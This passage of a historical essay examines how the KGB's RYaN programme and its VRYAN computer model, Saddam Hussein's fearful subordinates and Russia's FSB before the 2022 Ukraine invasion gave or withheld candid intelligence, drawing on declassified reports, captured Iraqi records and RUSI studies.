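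Markus Wolf headed East German foreign intelligence, which supplied much of the material. He wrote in 1984 that the services had to avoid being deceived by faulty indicators and keep asking whether a development really amounted to a crisis.

By early 1985 KGB officers no longer took the threat of a surprise attack seriously. When the acting head of the London station raised the subject with a senior friend in Moscow, the friend answered with a swear word. Yet RYaN continued, and in September 1987 the KGB was still compiling summaries of attack indicators, one of which reported on the elimination of nuclear missiles. Fischer dates the end of the programme to November 1991, a month before the Soviet Union dissolved, when stations were still sending a report every two weeks.

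### How the model produced its score

The KGB developed its computer model, VRYAN, in the 1970s, before it began checking blood banks and lit windows for signs of nuclear attack. The model was meant to measure the "correlation of forces", the Soviet term for the overall balance of military, economic and political power between the two sides. The KGB told the Politburo, the small committee that ruled the country, that relations with the United States had become too complicated to assess without such a tool, and the Politburo approved the idea.

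The database held about 40,000 weighted elements. The Board did not have the individual elements, but understood that military and economic specialists had chosen them from the factors they considered decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, with help from prominent economists and military experts. The State Planning Committee contributed secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves.

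The model's designers fixed American power at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a percentage of it. They considered the Soviet Union safe from a first strike at 60 but wanted 70 to allow a margin of safety. A score of 40 was critical. If it fell lower, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. The Politburo received a monthly report.

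At first some people in the KGB hoped that technical progress would gradually raise the Soviet score, but it had fallen to 45 by 1984.

A score of this kind depends heavily on the weights. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the Soviet Union makes 120% as much steel as the United States and 10% as many computers. If steel has 70% of the weight and computers 30%, the Soviet score is 87, which is comfortably safe. With the weights reversed, it is 43, which is nearly critical. The scores differ only because the weights reflect different opinions about how much steel and computers matter in winning a war.

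The Second World War was a questionable guide. Factories and manpower mattered in that war because it lasted for years. Someone planning a surprise nuclear attack would care much more about how many enemy missiles would survive to hit back.

American intelligence later ran simulations that approximated VRYAN, to see how Soviet planners might have judged their position. In these simulations, the Soviet Union could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads it needed for its military objectives after a surprise American attack. The Board takes this as a sign of how vulnerable the Soviet leaders may have felt. But that was still about 1,500 nuclear warheads, and an American president would have had to be willing to accept retaliation on that scale before ordering an attack.

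### An unwelcome score and a familiar fear

On Soviet weakness, VRYAN seems to have been an unflattering source of a kind that rulers rarely have. Its scores, which apparently reached the Soviet leadership, put Soviet power at less than half of America's and falling. An official who wanted to please the Politburo would hardly have written that every month.

The score was less awkward for the KGB itself, though. Fischer notes that Soviet intelligence had a vested interest in a dire view of American intentions, since warning of an attack made it more important. The people who ran the model therefore had less reason to soften a low score than an economics minister would have. This makes VRYAN weaker evidence than it first appears that using a machine produces candid reports.

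The larger weakness was the KGB analysts' premise that the United States might be inclined to attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. VRYAN did not test this premise. It measured the two sides' strength, and its designers had decided beforehand what each level of strength would mean. Because they had defined a gap in strength as danger, no figure the 200 employees entered could have shown that a much stronger America preferred peace.

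Evidence outside the model counted against the premise. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them on the Soviet Union. VRYAN's score had also dropped well below the supposedly safe level of 60 without an attack.

The premise probably came partly from Soviet military thinking. Soviet military writers consistently held that the side which launched a massed nuclear strike first would have an overwhelming advantage, and in Soviet exercises the enemy used large manoeuvres as cover for an attack. American analysts suggested in 1984 that Soviet leaders might be assuming Washington thought the same way. If so, the number the computer gave those leaders would have reflected their own doctrine.

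The Board suspects that the model especially appealed to the top Soviet leaders, almost all of whom had trained as engineers, because it was presented as scientific and reduced a confusing balance of power to a figure. This is a guess about why experienced politicians trusted it, but a reasonable one. They also already believed in what it was supposed to measure, the correlation of forces. According to Fischer, Marxist theoreticians in the 1970s were convinced that this had a scientific basis, and at that time they thought it favoured the Soviet Union. An engineer with that education might have asked whether the data were up to date without asking whether the correlation of forces meant anything.

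The Board says it is not clear how much VRYAN drove the Politburo's thinking. It found no sign that anyone had tied the model to military plans, and no evidence that the Politburo had planned what to do at a given score. Its report does include a claim that the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of its score falling below 40. Censors have removed the source of that claim, so outside readers cannot judge it, and it fits badly with the lack of evidence for such a plan.

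Fischer writes that the KGB concluded from a computer-based estimate in early 1981 that the Soviet Union was losing the Cold War, shortly before Andropov ordered the alert. If so, the model helped to start the search for signs of attack. But he cites only a 1995 newspaper article for the estimate. American analysts who studied VRYAN in 1988 said only that its results might have added to the sense of urgency at KGB headquarters.

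### The dispute over the 1983 war scare

Analysts have disagreed since the 1980s about whether Soviet leaders really expected an attack. They argue mainly about Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise from 7 to 11 November 1983 in which headquarters staff practised the release of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union reacted more strongly than it had to earlier Able Archer exercises. Its air units suspended all flights except reconnaissance from 4 to 10 November, and crews moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage sites to the units that would use them.

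The Board concluded that the Soviets were "genuinely worried" but that the depth of their worry was hard to gauge, partly because American intelligence saw no large-scale preparations for war. The National Security Archive uses Soviet and East European documents to argue that the fear was real, but accepts that there is no evidence a Soviet launch was imminent. Other writers have called the episode a "non crisis".

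Sceptics can cite well-placed Soviet officers. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, who became chief of the General Staff in 1984, dismissed Gordievsky's accounts as "self-serving falsifications" and said he had felt no immediate threat of war. General Viktor Yesin, who served in the missile forces during Able Archer, recalled that his forces went on combat alert. He said they knew NATO was holding an exercise but could not fully exclude a real strike. Andrian Danilevich, a senior strategist, remembered great tension in 1983 but no sense in the General Staff that an attack was imminent. He thought the KGB had perhaps exaggerated the danger because its officers did not understand military affairs.

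A stronger version of the sceptical case, that the Soviet government staged the scare, does not explain why Soviet officials also warned of war in secret. Jeremy Azrael of the RAND Corporation, whose view Fischer reports and rejects, thought the scare was coordinated for Western audiences to stop NATO from stationing new missiles in West Germany. The Kremlin certainly used the danger of war in its propaganda. But the KGB sent the same message in secret orders to its own stations, and Andropov privately lobbied the Czechoslovak intelligence service to join the search. American analysts judged in 1985 that Moscow had probably not meant those orders to leak.

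Documents from several former Soviet-bloc archives have also largely confirmed Gordievsky's description of RYaN, although he had an obvious interest in seeming important and the British government used his reports to influence President Reagan. However, the text of Andropov's May speech does not mention the name RYaN or the cooperation with military intelligence that Gordievsky had described.

The fear also had causes outside the Kremlin. In 1981 a fleet of 83 American and allied ships evaded Soviet surveillance and entered northern waters, and in the spring of 1983 US Navy aircraft made a mock bombing run over a Soviet-held island in the Pacific. The Pershing II missiles due in West Germany that winter had an official range of 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow. Soviet specialists put the range at 2,500 kilometres and expected only a few minutes' warning.

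The evidence suggests that the fear was real but much stronger in some institutions than in others. It was strongest in the KGB leadership and among a few members of the Politburo, weaker in the General Staff, and nearly absent among the officers in London who supplied the reports. Even Andropov wavered. He told the East German security minister, Erich Mielke, that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one, then added, "Maybe I am wrong."

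By the autumn of 1984 the leaders were calming down. The Board thinks the most important reason was probably that the attack they had expected for more than two years had not happened. Neither the field reports nor the model seems to have reassured them.

### What American analysts got wrong

The Board wrote its report mainly to criticise American intelligence agencies. In two formal estimates in May and August 1984, the agencies said they believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. They attributed Soviet talk of war to propaganda and explained each unusual military measure separately as routine, training or politics. In the May estimate they also admitted that they had inadequate information on how Soviet leaders thought and had not been able to examine in detail how Moscow had assessed recent NATO exercises. They acknowledged only deep in the text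 that the Soviet fear of war might be real.

Part of the trouble was that the Americans knew they were not going to attack. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, thought an American attack so preposterous that he found it hard to believe anyone in Moscow could fear one. The Board calls this mirror-imaging, the assumption that an adversary thinks as we do.

It recommended that on questions of this importance analysts should set out each main interpretation, roughly how probable it is, and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. As an invented example, suppose there is an 80% chance that the war scare is propaganda and a 20% chance that it is real. Ignoring a real fear might lead to provocative exercises and even war, a harm we could score as 100. Taking propaganda seriously would lead to some unnecessary caution and a little embarrassment, which we could score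 as 5. Dismissing the fear then has an expected harm of 20 (20% of 100), compared with 4 (80% of 5) for taking it seriously, even though the fear is probably not real.

One objection to the Board's proposal is that a fear of serious mistakes also produced RYaN. Fischer describes RYaN as an explicit worst-case method, and a government that looks only at the worst case can justify almost any alarm. But the Board's analysts would also have to write down the harmless explanations and give each a probability, which the KGB's instructions did not ask its officers in London to do.

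In 1988 American intelligence analysts revised their view and accepted that the reporting on VRYAN was reliable and that the search for signs of attack had grown out of concern at a high political level. They put this in a restricted annex to an estimate that was not written for policymakers. That December, a more widely circulated estimate repeated the old doubts.

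## Saddam Hussein and his inner circle

The American-led forces that overthrew Saddam Hussein in April 2003 captured his government's files in bulk, along with many of the people who had written them, whereas historians obtained the KGB's papers slowly and in pieces. Saddam had been president of Iraq since 1979. He fought Iran from 1980 to 1988, invaded Kuwait in 1990, lost a war to an American-led coalition in 1991, and then crushed uprisings by Iraq's Shia and Kurds.

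### Documents, tapes and prisoners

Kevin Woods and a small team spent two years studying this material for the American military. Their report, the Joint Center for Operational Analysis' *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006), draws on thousands of Iraqi documents and dozens of interviews with senior officers and officials, many of them in American custody.

The researchers give good reasons to distrust the prisoners. Some wanted to seem cooperative in the hope of favours, and others wanted to hide how influential they had been. Ali Hassan al-Majid, Saddam's cousin, had an impressive memory, except of his own actions and decisions. It also suited nearly all of them to blame Saddam, because if he punished anyone who told him the truth, ministers and generals did not have to explain why they had kept quiet.

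The documents have a different weakness, because officials wrote them for their superiors. A cheerful report on a tank brigade shows what someone told Baghdad, but it is weak evidence of the brigade's condition. The tape recordings of Saddam's meetings are better evidence of how people spoke to him, because nobody in the room knew how things would end, though they can't show what an adviser thought and decided not to say. *A Survey of Saddam's Audio Files 1978–2001* (Woods, Palkki and colleagues, 2010) presents a selection of the recordings, which ends two years before the invasion.

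Many of the best stories come from one man, Lieutenant General Raad Hamdani, who commanded a corps of the Republican Guard, Saddam's best-equipped troops. He talked to the researchers for more than 20 hours. In his stories he is usually the one who was right, but the researchers found him truthful, and the documents they had reviewed supported his account of the war. He also admitted some mistakes, such as expecting a long bombing campaign before any ground attack.

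### How officials learned to keep quiet

At a low point in the war with Iran, in 1982, Saddam asked his ministers for candid advice. The health minister suggested he step down temporarily and return once there was peace. Saddam had him taken away, and the next day the minister's wife received his body in pieces. This account comes from a relative of the minister. The relative, who ran Iraq's weapons development agency, the Military Industrialization Commission, said the killing "powerfully concentrated the attention of the other ministers".

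Punishments did not have to be frequent to work, because officers told one another about them. Many knew of a brigadier general who had spent more than a year in prison for suggesting that American tanks might be better than Iraqi ones.

The 1998 regulations of the Fedayeen Saddam, a militia that Saddam created in 1994 to put down revolts, set out penalties for failure. A section commander would be executed if his section was defeated, a platoon commander if two of his sections were, and so on up to the commander of a whole area. The regulations also prescribed death for anyone who hid information about the security of the state. A commander who had lost a fight therefore risked execution whether he reported the defeat or concealed it, but if he concealed it he might not be caught. During the 2003 invasion, the militia's men died by the thousand, but party officials in the cities along the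 Euphrates reported that its attacks were enormously successful.

The people around Saddam also protected him from bad news. In December 2002, several Republican Guard commanders decided to tell him how unready their forces were. Shortly before the meeting, his personal secretary told them, "You must make him happy," and they lied to him instead.

Saddam knew his subordinates behaved this way. Woods and colleagues list a recording from July 1984 in which he worries that they are afraid to pass on bad news. In another, from the spring of 1991, Hussein Kamil tells him that his inner circle had been too scared to report the soldiers' low morale. Neither conversation seems to have changed much. His ministers remembered what had happened when he asked for candour in 1982.

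### What Saddam heard about his weapons

In late 2000 Saddam learned that about seventy military vehicles could not move, and he told his younger son Qusay to deal with it. Qusay found the money for repairs and sent a man to inspect the result. The vehicles stood in two rows of 35, clean and freshly painted. On a second inspection, the staff had to supply drivers to move them all across the vehicle park, and none of the vehicles would start. Qusay had already told his father that they worked, so he gave orders not to tell Saddam.

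The Joint Center for Operational Analysis found the same habit in weapons development. One senior Iraqi alleged that the leaders of the Military Industrialization Commission accepted orders for weapons they knew Iraq could not build, then faked plans and designs when Saddam asked about progress. Inventors outside the commission could also approach him directly. He rewarded those he liked with money and new cars, so badly paid university professors had good reason to exaggerate their results. In late 2002 Saddam ordered the commission to give a young hacker whatever he needed to infect American reconnaissance satellites with a computer virus.

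Hamdani described how one public rebuke from Saddam led others to change their reports. At a conference on 23 December 1995, Hamdani told Saddam that the Americans could see and destroy any large formation Iraq built. He proposed replacing the heavy armoured army with light infantry that would fight and withdraw, as the Vietnamese had. Saddam answered that if Hamdani were right, the officers in the hall would all have died in 1991. The other speakers, who had planned to say similar things, changed their papers. The air force, due to report about two days later, had planned to say that it would be finished by the end of 1996 for lack of spare parts and training. It instead reported that its capability would increase.

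Saddam may not have believed all this. Iraqi correspondence from the month before the conference concerns a secret visit by a Vietnamese general to exchange military experience, so he was interested in the same example he rebuked Hamdani for using. The Joint Center for Operational Analysis suspects that his anger was partly an act, because accepting Hamdani's argument would have meant admitting that Iraq had lost in 1991. Two months before the 2003 invasion, Saddam decided to keep the air force out of the war, and Iraqi crews buried some of its aircraft in sand. According to the air force's commander, Saddam thought the aircraft would be worse than useless against the coalition.

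The false reports could also have deceived foreign governments. The commission's annual report for 2002–2003 covered more than 170 research projects, worth an estimated 320 million dinars or more. A spy who stole it would have had a genuine official document, with budgets, and no easy way to tell which projects were real. An informant who believed his colleagues' claims would have repeated them sincerely.

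It is much harder to show that this happened. Before the war, American commanders had a fairly accurate idea of Iraq's tactical capabilities but were badly wrong about its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which the project left to another investigation. One explanation for that error, given in *Deterrence Lessons From Iraq* (Baram, 2012), is that Saddam had given these weapons up but wanted Iran and Iraq's own Shia population to think he might still have them. This explanation does not depend on officials lying, since Saddam himself would have done much of the deceiving.

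### The victory of 1991

The belief that Iraq had won the 1991 war kept its officers from learning anything from it. Saddam ordered studies of the war, which his generals could have used to tell him what had gone wrong, but the studies had to assume that invading Kuwait had been militarily sound. At one recorded review, the commander of the Republican Guard boasted that he had spread out his forces to make America's nuclear-tipped Pershing missiles useless. The Americans had not deployed any Pershing missiles, and spreading out had made his units easy targets for massed coalition tanks. Dispersing, digging in and hiding nevertheless became Iraq's unofficial doctrine for the next war.

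Saddam's claim of victory had some basis. The coalition had stopped without threatening his hold on power, and a ruler who cares most about surviving can reasonably call that a success. At first, he also seems to have understood the difference between surviving and winning militarily. Baram describes a closed meeting in March 1991 at which Saddam said that Iraq had been defeated from a technical point of view but had not lost the war. He compared the defeat to Uhud, a battle that the Prophet Muhammad lost before he won his war.

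The distinction faded over the next twelve years, as the Iraqi media kept celebrating a great victory and Saddam gave his commanders medals for it. An officer who wanted to explain why Iraq's tanks had burned had to contradict the president and most of his colleagues. Tariq Aziz, who was foreign minister during the war, told his captors that Saddam was in denial about having lost it.

### Guarding against a coup

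According to a senior Republican Guard officer, Saddam told the armed forces after the 1991 uprisings to secure the regime first, then prepare for regional threats, and only then defend against another American-led attack. After the war, an interrogator asked the director of military intelligence what he had expected from the coalition invasion. He replied, "We were more interested in Turkey and Iran."

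Saddam had reason to fear his own army. Iraqi officers had carried out six temporarily successful coups between 1936 and 1941, and his party had come to power through a coup in 1968. At least one of the failed plots of the 1990s involved members of the Republican Guard.

But Saddam's precautions against a coup also made it hard for anyone to find out what was going on. He kept the Republican Guard out of Baghdad and would not let the army have maps of the city. Only a separate force, the Special Republican Guard, could operate there, and its commander said he never coordinated with any other unit. Security officers stopped neighbouring units from comparing their defence plans. Generals often avoided one another even socially, in case they were suspected of plotting. Before Hamdani could begin a staff meeting, he had to make sure all the spies were in the room, so nobody in Baghdad would become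 suspicious.

Two division commanders talking freely could have caught a good many lies, since each knew the true state of his own troops. By the mid-1990s most people near the inner circle realised that everyone was lying, but a man who knows this still doesn't know how many tanks the next division has. Saddam, who received reports from all of them, was no better off. (Unlike the sensible boss in Prendergast's model, he also announced his opinions, so officers who never spoke to each other still knew what to write.)

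Saddam filled the important jobs according to the same priorities. The commander of the Special Republican Guard, which was to make the regime's last stand, was his cousin. Another general said that Saddam chose him because he was neither clever enough to be a threat nor brave enough to join anyone else's plot. Coalition planners had assumed that he must be one of Iraq's best officers, but he spent most of the war in hiding.

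### Advisers who disagreed

The captured records also contain a good deal of open disagreement. Baram, a historian of the Middle East at the University of Haifa, concludes that sycophancy affected Saddam's decisions less than one might expect. Most advisers did not challenge his optimistic claims, but usually at least one objected, and some of the objectors remained trusted lieutenants.

In late October 1990, nearly three months after the invasion of Kuwait, Saddam told his Revolutionary Command Council that Washington was reluctant to fight. He dismissed an announcement that it was sending another 100,000 troops to the region. Aziz, the regime's leading specialist on the United States, disagreed. He said the announcement amounted to a commitment to war, because the American government could not send so many soldiers and then back down without losing face at home. Saddam put the chance of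 an attack at no more than "50-50". The coalition attacked in January.

Saddam did not punish Aziz, who went on disagreeing with him. In 2002 Saddam drafted a speech to party leaders saying that the Americans would not attack because they had already achieved their goals in the region. Aziz persuaded him to cut some of it, but according to the Joint Center for Operational Analysis, Saddam repeated the claim in a public speech a month before the invasion. Aziz had been right twice in twelve years about a central question in Iraqi foreign policy, but had not changed Saddam's mind either time.

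Other objections had little more effect. Days before Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, al-Majid questioned Saddam's claim that the Iranians would back down without a war. Saddam grudgingly conceded that they might fight, but insisted that Iraq would win easily. Al-Majid was nevertheless still one of his closest advisers in 2003. In October 1994, when Saddam was considering a second invasion of Kuwait, some Republican Guard division commanders warned him that their forces could not yet fight the Americans. He reportedly thought about imprisoning the most outspoken of them, but in the end only told him again to read less. Even Hamdani, whom Saddam mocked in front of other officers for thinking like an American, later received command of a corps.

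In September 1990 General Nizar al-Khazraji, the army chief of staff, told Saddam that war with America was now inevitable and that Iraq would lose it. Saddam angrily ended the meeting before Khazraji had finished, and dismissed him before the fighting began.

It is not obvious why some of these men were safe. Aziz was a civilian with no troops, and al-Majid was family, which may have made their objections look less like the start of a plot. The subject of the objection probably mattered too. Aziz disputed a forecast about Americans, which Saddam could dismiss, while Khazraji told him his war was a mistake and the health minister suggested he step down.

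These cases show that lying explains only part of what Saddam got wrong. He was misinformed about the state of his army mainly because officers hid what they knew. When he misjudged American intentions, it was more often because he rejected the truth after hearing it from people he trusted. The tapes probably make his circle look more candid than it was, since they leave out the objections people kept to themselves. But Saddam let Aziz argue with him about Washington while keeping his generals from giving him pessimistic conclusions about Kuwait, so his circle could be candid on one subject and guarded on another.

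Baram gives another example, which suggests that better advice might not have saved Saddam. At a meeting in 2002, most of those present told him that only full disclosure about Iraq's weapons programmes could prevent an American attack. He let them speak and then refused. UN inspectors had caught Iraq lying many times, he said, so they would not believe the truth now and would just ask for more. His argument had some merit, and Baram is not sure that Washington would have accepted full disclosure. But Saddam was also telling himself that the French, the Germans or the Russians would prevent a war, which made it easier to refuse.

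### Foreign newspapers and television

Saddam also had access to information that no Iraqi official had softened. He followed American politics and sometimes watched Western satellite news during the 2003 war.

In the autumn of 1990 Saddam told his advisers that he had forbidden the intelligence services to draw conclusions about America from the press. He complained that when they had no hard facts, they "start deducing from newspapers, which is what I already know". He considered analysing America his own specialty. The ban made some sense, because a ruler gains little from paying spies to summarise articles he has read. But it left him with nobody who had the standing to tell him what those articles meant.

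Saddam's intelligence services could not have offered him much of a second opinion. They collected studies by serious American analysts, but gave equal weight to publications from the fringe politician Lyndon LaRouche. Few officials had internet access, and most of those who did were afraid to use it because the secret police were watching. In late 1999 the security directorate complained that the state's ban on hostile websites was hindering its research.

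Much of what Saddam took from foreign news was roughly true. The United States had left Vietnam after losing about 58,000 soldiers, whereas Iraq, by Hamdani's count, had lost 51,000 in a single battle with Iran. The Americans had also left Somalia after losing fewer than twenty soldiers in one fight, and they had fought Serbia entirely from the air. Saddam concluded that Americans would not accept the casualties of a march on Baghdad. He is said to have given his lieutenants copies of *Black Hawk Down*, a film about the fighting in Somalia, partly as a lesson in how to beat the Americans.

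Saddam could find support for almost any view in a free press. In March 2002 a visitor who had just met American officials warned him categorically that Washington was preparing a massive operation against him. According to Baram, Saddam replied that the Americans were running into difficulties in Afghanistan and that President Bush's popularity showed signs of slipping. He predicted that they would not strike, or might hit only military targets. Pictures of American troops arriving in Kuwait would not have proved that war was coming either, because 30,000 had gone there in 1994 without a war.

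After the invasion began, Mohammed Saeed al-Sahaf, the information minister whom Western journalists nicknamed "Baghdad Bob", made claims of American defeats so absurd that viewers abroad laughed at them. The Joint Center for Operational Analysis found that his claims closely matched what party officials at the front were reporting to Baghdad. Checking those reports against Iraqi television would have given Saddam false confirmation, because both relied on the same officials.

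### The last days

By the end of March 2003, Hamdani's patrols had found American forces coming from the south, and he was convinced they would attack through a gap near Karbala, south-west of Baghdad. On 2 April Qusay summoned him and the other senior commanders to an emergency meeting. The defence minister, General Sultan Hashim Ahmad, brought an order from Saddam, who had decided that the past two weeks of fighting were a trick and that the real attack would come from Jordan, to the west. Hamdani said this was the opposite of what his corps was facing.

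A foreign ministry memorandum to Saddam's office, written the same day, independently supported Hamdani's view. It passed on a Russian intelligence report that the heaviest concentration of American troops was near Karbala. The Russians were right about the location, but they wrongly expected no assault on Baghdad until about 15 April. Nobody knows whether Qusay had seen the report.

Qusay hesitated and asked the others what they thought. Sultan Hashim said he could not tell whether Hamdani was right, but they should carry out the order. The army's chief of staff said they must all be "100 percent with Saddam". Qusay sent one of the strongest divisions to guard against an attack from Jordan. Before the meeting ended, an officer telephoned to say that American tanks were approaching a vital bridge over the Euphrates. Qusay looked alarmed, but the generals went back to discussing where to lay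 mines west of Baghdad.

On 6 April, according to Aziz, Saddam finally seemed to accept that his regime was ending. Around midnight, a few truthful battlefield reports and the foreign news began to affect his decisions, and he started giving orders to units that no longer existed.

The defence ministry issued a memorandum that same day assuring subordinate units that "We are doing great" and reminding staff officers to "avoid exaggerating the enemy's abilities". By then the coalition had destroyed almost all the corps and division headquarters in the fighting. The memorandum refers to a conference that Sultan Hashim chaired on 30 March, so its optimistic assessment may have been a week old. But American tanks were already within a hundred miles of Baghdad on 30 March.

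Sultan Hashim had fought in every Iraqi war since 1968, and fellow officers considered him one of the best commanders in the country. He told his interviewers in November 2003 that the Americans had not surprised Iraq's military professionals at all. If he too had expected what the Americans did, he did not say so on 2 April.

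## Russian intelligence before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine

The files of Vladimir Putin's government remain closed, so outsiders know less about what his officials told him before he invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 than about what Saddam heard from his. But Ukraine obtained some of the opinion surveys Russian intelligence commissioned, and let two British researchers read them. Outsiders can therefore compare some of what the Russian services knew with what they reportedly told Putin.

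Russia planned for a quick victory. On the first day, more than 30 helicopters took 300 paratroopers to Hostomel airport near Kyiv, where transport aircraft were supposed to land with more troops. In *Dead Water*, the Russian journalists Soldatov and Borogan (2022) compare this operation with the 1968 Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia, which began with landings at Prague airport and led to a swift occupation. They write that Ukrainian defenders at Hostomel killed most of the paratroopers and that the transport aircraft turned back.

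### Who informed Putin

The FSB, the domestic security service and main successor to the KGB, was the most important of the three Russian services that spied on Ukraine. It gained authority to work abroad in the late 1990s and covers the former Soviet republics. *The Ukraine war and the shift in Russian intelligence priorities* (Riehle, 2024) reports that the FSB's Fifth Service collects intelligence there and writes strategic analysis for the president. The foreign intelligence service, the SVR, also had agents in Ukraine. Military intelligence, the GRU, was strongest in technical collection. It once infected an app that Ukrainian gunners used to aim their artillery, and so learned their targets.

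Colonel General Sergei Beseda ran the Fifth Service. Most of its country teams had 10 to 20 people, but in July 2021 it expanded the Ukraine team into a Ninth Directorate of about 200 officers, according to *The Plot to Destroy Ukraine* (Watling and Reynolds, 2022). The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, published the report nine days before the invasion. Also in July 2021, Putin published an article on the "historical unity" of Russians and Ukrainians, whom he has described as one people. The new directorate's officers therefore knew his opinion of Ukraine almost from the day they began to study it.

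The directorate comes under the Fifth Service's Department for Operational Information. RUSI's *The Kaleidoscopic Campaigning of Russia’s Special Services* explains that this department directs the officers who handle agents and also assesses the countries they work in. This means it has to judge the value of its own network. If it had concluded in 2021 that most of its Ukrainian contacts were useless, it would have been reporting its own failure.

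### What the surveys found

The Ninth Directorate commissioned surveys across Ukraine, including a set in early February 2022. RUSI's *Ukraine Through Russia's Eyes*, which Reynolds and Watling wrote just after the invasion began, gives the results but no sample sizes. Most respondents were pessimistic about the future and worried about the cost of living, and had little faith in politicians.

| Institution | Respondents who trusted or supported it |
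|---|---|
| Army | 68% |
| Regional and municipal governments | over 40% |
| Police | 28% |
| Office of the president | 27% |
| Domestic security services | 23% |
| Parliament | 11% |
| Political parties | 8% |

An official who wanted to argue that the Ukrainian state would collapse could cite several poll results. President Volodymyr Zelensky's net approval rating was minus 34. Forty per cent of respondents said they would not defend Ukraine, and about half of those said they would "adapt and survive" in a war. They lived disproportionately in the south and east. The FSB had already planned occupation administrations for the regions east of the river Dnieper.

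The same surveys also gave an invader at least as much reason to worry. Many respondents who disliked Zelensky would still have voted for him over anyone else. The army was by far the most trusted institution, and 51% of respondents thought it could repel an invasion. Kyiv, the main target, differed markedly from the east, and its residents trusted civil society and volunteer groups.

The 40% is also easy to misread. An occupier needs to know how many people will resist, and even a small share of a large population can be many people. Suppose 40% of the adults in an imaginary country of 30 million adults would not defend it. If only one in twenty of the other 18 million took up arms or helped those who did, the invader would face 900,000 opponents, compared with the roughly 147,000 troops Russia had on Ukraine's border in mid-February.

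Distrust of politicians is a poor guide to how people will treat a foreign army, since someone who despises his president may still fight an invader. Opinions can also change quickly. About 90% of respondents knew of the Russian build-up, but most did not think it would necessarily lead to an invasion. RUSI concludes that the surveys may have measured opinion accurately but were of little use to the Russians in predicting how people would feel after an attack. Bombing has often made civilians hate the attacker and resist harder.

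Ukrainian counterintelligence officers also obtained copies of the directorate's earlier surveys. According to Watling and Reynolds, these had more questions about particular local politicians than about feelings towards Russia. The directorate was working out whom it could use to run occupied towns and who might organise resistance. In December 2021 it began holding wargames with the leaders of Russia's airborne forces, and together they worked on lists of supporters and targets.

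This looks like a framing failure. Even an accurate list of Ukrainian officials willing to work with Russia does not show whether anyone would obey them once Russia had installed them by force.

### What the Kremlin reportedly heard

According to Riehle, the Fifth Service's analysts reportedly assured Putin that Ukrainians would welcome the removal of their leaders and occupation by Russia. They expected an easy victory within a few days, with few Russian deaths. If they did write this, they went well beyond what the February surveys showed. People who say they won't fight for their country may still oppose an invasion, and a survey of civilians can't show how long a war will last.

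The evidence for the two halves of this comparison differs in quality. For the February surveys, Reynolds and Watling read the original documents and took reasonable measures to verify them. But the documents came from the Ukrainian authorities, who could choose what to show, and Reynolds and Watling have withheld their pictures of them to protect the people involved.

The evidence for the directorate's size and its wargames comes from interviews with intelligence officers, most of them Ukrainian, whom Watling and Reynolds identify only by letters. These officers had good access to information about Russian preparations, but they also had an interest in convincing Western visitors that the threat was serious.

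The evidence for what Putin heard is weaker still, since the FSB's assessments remain secret. Riehle repeats a story that an FSB officer boasted to a contact about having already picked out his apartment in Kyiv. Such boasts usually become public when Ukrainian or Western officials describe intercepted messages, so readers depend on what those officials choose to pass on. Accounts from unnamed Russians deserve the most caution, because the intelligence services compete and each has reason to blame a rival for the war's failures.

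If the apartment story is true, it suggests that the officer believed the forecast that Kyiv would fall. If he had just been telling his superiors what they wanted to hear, he would have had no reason to choose an apartment there.

Putin's remarks before the invasion are also indirect evidence that the surveys reached him. He spoke at length about the failures of Ukrainian government in terms that mirrored the survey results, and he may have read a summary. But he had thought poorly of Ukraine's government for years, so the similarity could be a coincidence, or the analysts could have presented the results in language they knew he liked.

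The FSB's informants probably added to its optimism, because it recruited among Ukrainians who were dissatisfied with their government. Prosecutors accused one employee of the cabinet secretariat of spying for the FSB, which he denied. He had openly opposed the government and wanted to move to Russia. An informant with such views can report accurately on the documents he sees at work and still give a poor idea of what other Ukrainians think.

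The FSB did have a real network in Ukraine, though, which gave its officers some reason for confidence. By January 2023 Ukraine's security service claimed to have exposed more than 600 Russian agents since the invasion began, and Ukraine's interior minister thought Russian forces had known where Ukrainian units were before the attack. BBC's *Russian spies more effective than army, say experts* reports RUSI's later judgement that Russia's intelligence and security services were more successful in Ukraine than its army.

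### The televised meeting of 21 February

Three days before the invasion, Putin asked his Security Council whether Russia should recognise the independence of Donetsk and Luhansk, two regions of eastern Ukraine with Russian-backed separatist governments. He called on his ministers and spy chiefs one by one in a large Kremlin hall. Reuters (2022) reported that state television showed the meeting and a presenter called it "unprecedented footage".

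*Russian War Report* (2022), by the disinformation research group DFRLab, describes a meeting that lasted about ninety minutes and appeared highly choreographed. Alexander Bortnikov, the head of the FSB, claimed that Ukraine had directly attacked Russian territory. Sergei Shoigu, the defence minister, said Ukraine had started a war against Donetsk and could soon pose a nuclear threat. The report traces these claims to disinformation and incidents that Russia had arranged. Bortnikov may not have been deceiving Putin, who could well have known the claims were false. Bortnikov and Putin may both have been performing for the television audience.

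Sergei Naryshkin, the head of the SVR, began by supporting a suggestion to give Western governments one last chance. Putin asked whether he was proposing negotiations and told him to speak plainly. Naryshkin, visibly flustered, said he supported bringing the two regions into Russia. Putin told him they were not discussing that, and Naryshkin then gave the expected answer.

In *The Personal Politics of Putin's Security Council Meeting*, Galeotti (2022) calls the council the president's echo chamber. He argues that Putin had clearly already decided to recognise the regions, although Putin told the meeting he would decide later. The meeting is therefore poor evidence of what his officials believed, but better evidence of how risky it was to hesitate. Any official there who had doubts about a larger war saw how Putin treated a spy chief who gave the wrong answer on the easier question of recognising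 the regions.

Naryshkin, who kept his job, may have had doubts of his own. The BBC article describes a RUSI claim that he told Putin before the invasion that more time was needed to prepare. If he did, Putin rejected at least one unwelcome warning about the timing.

### What outsiders expected

People outside Russia had nothing to fear from Putin, but many of them also misjudged the coming war.

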